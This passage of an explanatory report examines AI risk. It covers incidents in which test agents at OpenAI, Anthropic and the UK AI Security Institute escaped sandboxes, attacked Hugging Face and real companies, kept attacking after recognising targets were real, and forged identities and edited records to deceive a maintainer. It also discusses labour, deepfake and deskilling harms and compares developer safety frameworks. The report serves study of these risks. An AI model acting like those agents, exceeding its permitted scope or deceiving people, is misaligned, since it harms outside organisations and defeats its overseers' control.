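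People could have stopped the agents earlier. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents misusing the server during an ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found, set up a new server and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board running the next day. OpenAI says the managers handling incidents did not understand at the time how significant the board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

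The worst of the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack to one of its models only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems.

The independent investigation has its own weaknesses. OpenAI set the period it covered and could remove confidential details. The investigators had six days on site and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the records. They warn that the model's summaries may have been too charitable to the agents.

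### Three breaches found in old test records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments.

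Claude Opus 4.7 was the agent in four of the runs. When it had trouble reaching the fictional company it was meant to attack, it attacked a real one with the same name. In each run it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. In the last case, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

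The unreleased model was the newest of the three, so newer models may be better at stopping. But Anthropic warns against concluding much from three incidents in three different test scenarios.

### Invented people in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident while comparing seven models on two simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the systems, and AISI shut down the tests within about an hour.

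AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. These rates apply only to an unusually permissive test, and several of the actions were part of one continuous effort.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer refused to accept the code.

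### The damage so far

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private data. The worst of Anthropic's cases exposed login details and a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. AISI has found no real-world harm from its runs. The known damage is therefore stolen data and passwords and the cost of investigating and repairing systems, with no known deaths or injuries.

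This harm is far below the developers' definitions of severe harm. If Hugging Face and Anthropic's three organisations had each lost $10 million, an invented figure, the total across several incidents would be $40 million. The threshold in OpenAI's governance document is $1 billion for a single incident, which is 25 times as much. The threshold in its Preparedness Framework, on the lowest plausible reading, is $200 billion, or 5,000 times as much.

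The harm might have been greater if the agents had had different goals. One had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and wrote that it should hold off because of the ethical risks. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In the British case, the malicious code could have reached everyone who used the open-source project if the maintainer had been less careful. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

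### Whether these systems were weapons

The testers had told these agents to attack something, and had switched off safeguards so that the agents could do it well. The agents are therefore close to being weaponised systems, but they count as unweaponised because the intended targets were practice systems that nobody depended on, and the testers wanted to measure an ability, not hurt anyone. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

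The July cases show that an agent can do damage that no person intended. They are weaker evidence about office assistants, because the agents in those cases already had orders to break into a practice target.

OpenAI's training tasks from May are more relevant, although the agents did far less damage. The agent filling in a spreadsheet tried to break through the server, and one of the agents looking for the protein file used a Hugging Face user's access token that someone had left exposed online. Neither agent had been told to attack anything. However, both incidents happened in training, without the protections that OpenAI puts around the products it sells.

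### Bad test set-ups or disregard for limits

The victim reported the break-in to the authorities before anyone had named the attacker, so it is hard to believe that it was a publicity stunt to show off the power of new models, as some commentators suspected, according to the legal news service Out-Law. AISI, moreover, is a government body with no model to sell.

The more serious dispute is over how much the tests were to blame. Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Claude had reason to think everything it encountered was simulated, and Anthropic believes a clear statement of which systems were off limits would probably have kept it away from them. AISI's test had similar faults. According to Out-Law, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden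 to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the task.

The other explanation is that agents pursue their goals past limits they know about. ExploitGym's instructions explicitly allowed the agents to use only one specified weakness, and the agents put enormous effort into getting round that rule. OpenAI itself calls their actions misaligned with the goals of the tasks. In AISI's test, some agents went beyond the permitted limits even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after recognising that it was real.

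If false information is the main cause, an agent that knows which systems are real and off limits should leave them alone, and incidents should become rare once testers fix their set-ups. If persistence is the main cause, agents will sometimes cross limits wherever they get stuck, including in ordinary office work, and longer tasks will give them more chances to do so. OpenAI's data fit the second prediction, since agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. False information explains much of what Mythos 5 did with the software package in Anthropic's test, but it doesn't explain the attack on Hugging Face, because many of those agents wrote that they were out of bounds.

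A persistent model can be less dangerous in an ordinary product than in a test version. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in its commercial coding agent, and the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs it checked. OpenAI produced these results itself, on the test where it already knew what had gone wrong.

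Even a hundredfold reduction can leave many incidents when enough people use a product. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 in 100 blocked tasks without these protections, and in 1 in 10,000 with them. If customers gave agents a million blocked tasks a day, the agents would still break a rule 100 times a day. Most violations might be small, like using another branch's password. But an office agent often starts with real passwords, files and payment details, whereas the agents at OpenAI had to break out of a closed environment before they could affect anything outside it.

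AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is only partly reassuring, because neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed that Claude had broken in.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover either question. An experiment with ordinary office tasks could help to answer them. Researchers would give agents accurate information and the usual safeguards, make half of the tasks impossible, and count how often the agents broke a stated rule. Violations should be rare in both halves if bad test set-ups were the whole problem, but much more common in the impossible half if persistence is to blame.

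## How widespread use can disrupt work, public information and institutions

The use of AI tools by many organisations can cause harm even when each use is reasonable. This can happen when the tools are similar and react to the same events in the same way, or faster than people can follow, as in the imaginary insulin shortage. Investigators cannot trace such harm to a single step that went wrong, as they can by reading the records of an agent that broke into a server.

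### The flash crash of 2010

Software much simpler than today's AI models has already caused this kind of harm. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated and traced much of the fall to a mutual fund company that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts whose value follows the stock market. The company's program kept sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

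Such a rule normally keeps a seller from selling more than the market can absorb, because the program sells less when few others are trading. But other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. In a simplified example, if the market trades 1,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 90 in the next. If the fast traders pass those 90 around ten times, they add 900 trades to the usual 1,000, and the program then sells 171. As prices fell, many firms' programs stopped trading, so buyers became scarce as sales increased.

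Critch and Russell write that US shares lost more than $1 trillion in value within minutes. Futures stopped falling after the exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large orders he meant to cancel. US authorities said these orders had contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. But fake orders can move a market only if other traders react to them, and that day most of the reactions were automatic.

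The five-second halt worked because one exchange controlled trading in those futures. Nobody has similar control over hiring or what people believe, and harm in those areas can build up over years.

### Fewer first jobs

Suppose an accounting firm usually hires ten graduates a year, but starts giving some of their routine work to an AI model and hires eight. It lays nobody off, and its clients notice no difference. If thousands of firms do the same, many graduates can't find a first job, and ten years later the firms are short of experienced accountants. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because the graduates it pays to train can leave for a rival.

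The best-known evidence that something like this is happening comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses monthly payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million US employees and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

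The 19% gap came from fewer hires, not more departures, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. But the gap among young workers was still widening, up from 15% in July 2025.

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and adjusted for other possible causes:

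| Adjustment | Shortfall in young people's employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Adjusting for education makes the biggest difference, and the last figure is no longer statistically significant. It is hard to know which row to believe. If the pandemic damaged students' education, the adjustment correctly removes a cause unrelated to AI. But models may be especially good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

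The payroll sample is also unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a large national survey. The two sources did agree closely on professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effects.

### The remote-work explanation

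Most office jobs that a model can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that many researchers have mistaken the effect of remote work for the effect of AI. A beginner who works from home is harder to supervise and learns more slowly from colleagues, so a firm gains less by hiring one.

Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. According to Fortune (2026), entry-level hiring fell by 14% to 29% depending on the country, while senior hiring rose by 5% to 21%. When considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler included both in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI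 effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

The timing is also evidence against AI as the cause of the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), Harvard economist David Deming points out that the fall seems to have begun about six months before ChatGPT appeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with their own payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead. They also note that by late 2022 the exposed occupations had lost only the extra gains they made during the pandemic. If the decline were only a reversal of those gains, the gap should have stopped growing then, but it grew for more than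 three further years. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

Studies of other outcomes tend to find less of an effect. Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, cite work by Fairlie and Wu that found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent US graduates. Exposed jobs can decline without raising graduate unemployment, because a graduate who doesn't become a programmer may become a teacher or stay at university. Rost and Stephany also cite a study of 110 economies, which found that job advertisements fell in the more exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

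### A natural experiment with a coding assistant

The strongest evidence that AI itself reduces junior hiring comes from programming. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 multinational firms that used GitHub, a platform for managing code, before it launched GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, for businesses in January 2023. Large firms find it easiest to buy new software when their contract comes up for review. GitHub had fixed the review dates before Copilot existed, so the timing of a firm's review had no obvious connection to its hiring plans.

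A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Raymond and Dillon estimate that in firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, it cut technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. Firms didn't dismiss more people, which fits the payroll data.

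Review dates had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff afterwards. Both checks make it less likely that the result is explained by the reviews themselves or by a general hiring freeze. One of the two researchers works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, although a finding that Copilot reduces entry-level hiring is unlikely to help promote the product.

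These findings cover large firms and one occupation, and the people those firms didn't hire may have found work at smaller companies. On present evidence, AI has probably made it harder to get a first job in programming, but it is still unclear whether it has done so for young graduates in general.

### Fabricated media and the discounting of real evidence

A convincing fake recording once took skill and money to make, but now almost anyone can make one. Each fake is ordinary misuse with a culprit and a victim. Structural harm arises as fakes become common, because people who can't check each one either believe some of them or start to doubt everything, including genuine recordings.

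The fake recording before Slovakia's 2023 election shows how hard it is to measure even the first effect. It appeared two days before the vote and imitated a well-known journalist and Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia. His party won about 18% of the vote and Robert Fico's Smer won about 23%, a gap of about 150,000 out of roughly 3 million votes. To change which party came first, the clip would have had to move about 75,000 voters from Šimečka to Fico, or keep about 150,000 of Šimečka's supporters at home.

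A clip that spreads across a small country could have changed the election result, but polls had already shown a close race, and the returns don't show who heard the recording or what they would otherwise have done. Those who call it the first election decided by a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI) are relying mainly on the order of events, though sceptics can't prove that the recording had no effect.

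Later cases are also inconclusive. In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. She won by a wide margin. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, AI-made pictures of his arrest spread widely while few genuine ones were available. Neither the bulletin nor the pictures are known to have affected later events. Although Maduro really had been captured, the pictures added to the number of realistic images that don't record real scenes.

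Such images can benefit people who have something to hide. Suppose that 1 in 100 damaging recordings of politicians is fake, and that listeners can't tell which. A politician who calls a recording fake is probably lying. If the share rises to 1 in 5, the same denial is true a fifth of the time, so a cautious listener has to take it more seriously. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a genuine photograph of a crowd waiting for his opponent, Kamala Harris, was made with AI.

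The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals. Politicians who dismissed a written report as misinformation won back some support, but the same denial did little against video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so denying a real video may work better now.

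The weakest part of this argument is the claim that more fakes lead to worse decisions. Most fabricated clips reach few people, and many who share them already hold the view that the clip supports. Newspapers, courts and election officials can also check where a recording came from, and people can learn to wait for the results. These checks help least in the last hours before a vote and for local events that no journalist covers.

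### Lost skills and nominal oversight

Developers and regulators often rely on a person to check what an AI system does. That person needs the skill to notice mistakes, and people keep a skill by using it. If the system does most of the work, the people checking it get less practice, and over time they may approve whatever it produces.

Some of the best evidence comes from doctors in Poland. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They looked only at examinations that doctors did without the software, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell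 from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors were experienced, so poor training alone doesn't explain the result. But only 19 took part, and comparing two periods can't rule out other changes in the patients or the doctors' workload. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises the detection rate while it is on. A hospital might therefore find more growths overall and still have doctors who miss more of them when the software fails.

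The same trade-off can hide a loss of oversight. In an invented example, an office decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and its staff get 1,000 of them wrong. It then buys software that makes 2,000 mistakes a year, but skilled reviewers catch 90% of them, so only 200 get through. If the reviewers lose practice and catch only 60%, 800 get through. The office sees no reason to worry, because it still makes fewer mistakes than it did without the software. If an update then raises the software's mistakes to 10,000, the out-of-practice reviewers let 4,000 through. Skilled reviewers would have let through 1,000, the same number the office got wrong before it bought the software.

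When many institutions use the same software, they also share its errors. Critch and Russell imagine a free program that predicts from public data whether someone will soon be arrested. Employers all use it to screen applicants, so a person it misjudges can't turn to an employer who judges differently. Some of the innocent people it flags can't find work and turn to theft. The police also use the program to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more people of the kind it flagged. When officials check the program against arrest records, the arrests appear to confirm its predictions.

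Fewer first jobs would make the loss of skills worse, because today's beginners are the future supervisors. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing extra staff for a long time. A randomly chosen half were told that the work was standardised, and the rest that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers given the complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale, and attached slightly more importance to human oversight, by 0.15 points. This suggests that managers value judgement, but beginners have traditionally acquired it through the simple tasks that managers are more willing to give to AI. The managers were responding to an imagined case, and Rost and Stephany leave open how firms will produce the experienced workers they still want.

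### Why the cause is hard to establish

Measuring AI's effect on a society is difficult because researchers can't observe what would have happened in the same society without it.

Researchers often compare firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, but the two groups differed from the start. Firms that later bought Copilot were already larger and hiring more people each month, so a simple comparison could have made it look as if the tool created jobs. Comparing the same firms before and after adoption can also mislead, because technical hiring fell even at firms that never adopted Copilot during the study. Their average monthly hiring rate for technical workers dropped from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic trends account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022.

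Comparing hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't can't show AI's effect on jobs across the whole economy. If a firm with AI takes customers from a rival without it, the rival may hire fewer people too. AI has then reduced hiring at both firms, so the difference between them understates the total loss of jobs. If the rival instead hires the beginners whom the first firm turned away, the difference overstates the loss.

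The causes may also be impossible to separate. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate tasks and put the routine ones in a form a machine could read. A manager who no longer shares an office with a colleague has to write each task down, and a model can follow written instructions. If AI then takes over the task, remote work and AI were both necessary for the job loss, and no calculation can fairly divide responsibility between them.

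Effects on public information and skills are even harder to study, because no records like payroll data show what people believe or how well they could do their jobs without AI. Introducing AI gradually would make the effects on skills easier to measure. For example, a health service could give diagnostic software to a randomly chosen half of its hospitals a year early, then regularly test how well doctors in both groups diagnose without it. Researchers can't run the same experiment with fabricated media, because it can reach any voter with a phone.

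### The case that societies adapt

Earlier technologies also destroyed jobs, and most people still work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves note that employment and real wages eventually grew strongly after computers spread, though some workers benefited more than others. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) suggests why the early evidence may look worse than the outcome. Existing firms can cut jobs quickly, while many new jobs come later, in businesses that don't exist yet. In US data since 1978, each group of new businesses kept about 80% of its initial employment, and later groups added to the total.

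Some new demand for workers has already appeared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, but another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. AI also helps many people do their existing jobs, and in experiments, beginners have often gained the most. Institutions can adapt too. After the flash crash, regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too fast.

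Lambert and Schindler think better management can solve young workers' problems if remote work is the main cause, since firms can learn to train and supervise people at a distance. They say stronger policies would be necessary if AI were the main cause.

Even if the job market recovers in the long run, people who start work during the transition may still be worse off. A poor start can lower their earnings for years, and the new jobs may go to younger people with different training. The comparison with past transitions also holds only if people keep an advantage over machines in enough tasks, which is less certain for a technology that can learn many kinds of work.

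### Routes to severe harm

Developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out gradual harms, but OpenAI's two thresholds for severity are still useful for judging how large those harms are. The lower threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in one incident, and the higher is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The clearest way for widespread use to cause serious harm is through fast, closely connected systems. Paper losses in the flash crash passed the higher figure, but most were recovered within the hour, and exchanges can cancel trades. A similar chain reaction among systems that order medicines or control electricity could kill people before anyone restored the supply.

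Fabricated media could cause large losses by starting a panic. In March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank announced real losses, its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. No AI fakes were involved, but a forged recording of a bank's chief executive admitting to such losses might start a similar run. A sound bank could survive the run with help from the central bank, so the fake would have to appear when people already had reason to worry. Distorted elections and a general loss of trust are also serious, but they don't meet either threshold because their main harm isn't measured in deaths or dollars.

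Widespread use of AI could harm workers through losses that build up slowly. In an invented example, if 500,000 young people each earned $10,000 a year less for 40 years, they would lose $200 billion in total. Current evidence does not show a loss that large. Even if it happened, there would be no single incident, and the people harmed might never know that AI was the reason.

Lost skills would be most dangerous if the AI system people relied on suddenly failed. If an outage disabled the same diagnostic software at 1,000 hospitals, and one more patient died at each because doctors were out of practice, a single incident would have led to 1,000 deaths. No such event is known, and hospitals can reduce the danger by having doctors regularly work without the software.

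Critch and Russell describe the most extreme route in a story they call the "production web". Companies automate management because automated firms make decisions faster, and those that keep people in charge lose business. The automated firms, which span mining, construction, transport and manufacturing, come to trade mostly with one another until together they need no human workers. Their pursuit of growth and profit gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By the time people agree that this is harmful, they depend on the companies for basic goods and can't shut them down.

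The story is fiction, and its weakest assumption is that governments would fail to act while the damage was still limited. Critch and Russell answer that people also built the fossil fuel industry, and have found it very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

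## Which risks developers choose to assess

In their safety frameworks, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic set out which dangers they test their models for. All three have thresholds for help with biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. They disagree about manipulation, and none has a threshold for lost jobs, lost skills or emotional dependence on a chatbot.

### From a worry to a threshold

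Developers usually add a risk to a framework by writing a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm with a model, and by what steps. A threat model for a biological attack might follow someone with a little laboratory training from the first idea to the release of a virus, and mark the steps where a chatbot could help. The developer then works out what a model would need to be able to do to make the attack realistic. That ability becomes a capability threshold, and a model that reaches it needs extra safeguards.

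Google first looks for the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause that harm. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews and approves the threat models. The company may consult academics, industry bodies and governments, but they have no vote.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI gives the clearest account of why some risks qualify and others don't. Since April 2025 it has given a capability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

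- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could be large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** people could not bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
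- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

Three capabilities are in this group: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Five more are "Research Categories", for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests: acting alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

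OpenAI has not published ratings for the dangers it leaves out. The ratings in this table are the author's judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Pathway to harm | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | Criteria it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills for attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | None clearly |
| Deliberate manipulation | Yes | Partly | Unproven | Partly | Mostly no | The last, perhaps severity |
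| Harm to users | Yes | Partly | Unproven | Partly | Mostly no | The last, perhaps severity |
| Agents that exceed their instructions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps measurability |
| Disruption of society | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly no | Measurability and the last |

The risk that a model helps someone carry out an attack fits the criteria best, although the laboratory trial with novices gives some reason to doubt that this risk is net new. There is less reason to doubt it for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out most of the attack itself.

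The criterion is about harm on the framework's scale, so the rating for harm to users can be right even though nobody can reverse a death. Thousands of deaths would probably build up over many separate conversations, so the company would have time to notice and change the product if it was watching for the harm.

Agents are the hardest case. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted several days and killed nobody, but an agent that disabled a hospital's systems could kill patients before anyone reacted. The risk is difficult to measure because an agent's behaviour depends on details such as whether its task is possible and whether a target appears real to it. OpenAI put long-range autonomy among its Research Categories because it considered the threat models too immature. But fifteen months before the break-in, OpenAI had warned in its framework, under cyberattacks, that a model able to escape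 its test environment could make it harder for the company to track every other risk.

A risk that fails any of the five criteria is excluded, however much harm it could do. The last criterion excludes many risks that develop slowly. A sudden chain reaction among automated systems could meet it, but a gradual loss of entry-level jobs could not, even if it caused hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

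### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

Developers choose whether to assess manipulation, and OpenAI once tracked it. The company's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), included persuasion as one of four categories, with a scale of risk levels. A model at the "high" level would be about as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a country. At the "critical" level, it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

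OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws that help people identify AI-made content. It also wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which one it failed. Persuasion most likely failed the last criterion, and perhaps severity too. Measurability alone would be a weak reason, since researchers have compared models' persuasiveness in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

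OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead address persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revised Model Spec of 29 October 2026 includes honesty and human agency among its five main values, but OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow it.

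In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, rejected OpenAI's reasoning. He agrees that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but he doesn't think it could cope with a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. He thinks the purpose of such a framework is to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. His argument is stronger for future models than for today's, whose effects on political opinion are moderate and mostly fade within months. But OpenAI's original scale had levels well above what today's models can do, so the company could have used it to notice if models became much more persuasive.

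### How manipulation came back

In May 2026, OpenAI returned manipulation to its published list of risks in a new document, the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the new document described how its practices met new laws. The Frontier Governance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It gives three tiers of capability for each of the first three risks but none for manipulation.

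OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This argument is good when applied to organised influence operations, because a test of one conversation can't reveal that 5,000 fake accounts are spreading the same story. A team that watches for linked accounts may find them.

Monitoring works less well against a sudden jump in a model's persuasive ability. It can detect misuse only once people have access to the model, and developers can't monitor a model that someone has stolen or runs on their own computer. A test before release would at least show that the new model was much more persuasive than the last.

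Google, by contrast, added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale.

Google doesn't give a number for "substantially", and the word is hard to apply even to its own experiments. Gemini 3 Pro substantially changed people's views about investments, which can be a high-stakes subject, but the investments were imaginary. To apply the threshold, an assessor has to judge whether a result like this means the model could cause severe harm in the real world, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

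Google agrees with part of OpenAI's reasoning. It expects manipulation to cause harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google treats these as reasons to avoid very costly protection against theft of the model, but it keeps the threshold. This is a better use of the argument than OpenAI's, because slow harm leaves more time to respond only if someone is measuring it. Google's findings from Britain and America did not carry over to India, which supports some of OpenAI's doubts about testing. A developer can still use experiments as an early warning and rely on monitoring to find actual campaigns.

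### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It released the third version in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and version 3.4 in July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). The policy has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons.

The first, CB-1, concerns weapons that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with a serious potential for catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities, and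 perhaps a few hundred such experts worldwide.

The other two thresholds cover models that could sabotage important work without anyone noticing, and models that could automate or dramatically speed up research. The research threshold could apply to energy, robotics or weapons development, but for now Anthropic tests models against it only in AI research.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
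| Risks with thresholds or tiers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, loss of control | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, stealth | Existing and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| Main test for weapons | Meaningful help to novices with a known biological or chemical threat | Help that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Significant help to people with basic technical training |
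| Faster AI research | "Critical" if progress is five times as fast as in 2024 | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Progress twice as fast as the earlier rate |
| Manipulation | Named as a risk, without tiers | Exploratory threshold | No threshold, but the usage policy bans deceptive campaigns |
| Dependence, jobs and skills | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

The developers' criteria for weapons risk look alike but require different evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly consider what a model enables someone to do. Google considers how much expected harm the model adds, which also depends on how many people would try and how much damage each success would cause. If a model gave novices real help with a weapon that almost nobody wanted to use, it might cross OpenAI's threshold for "high" capability but not Google's. Google's criterion is closer to what matters, but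 it requires an estimate of the number of future attackers, which testing a model can't provide.

Google has also added a lower threshold for weapons that could cause "significant but not severe harm", which helps cover attacks that would be terrible but not catastrophic. A separate threshold covers models that are good enough at avoiding oversight that Google can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control.

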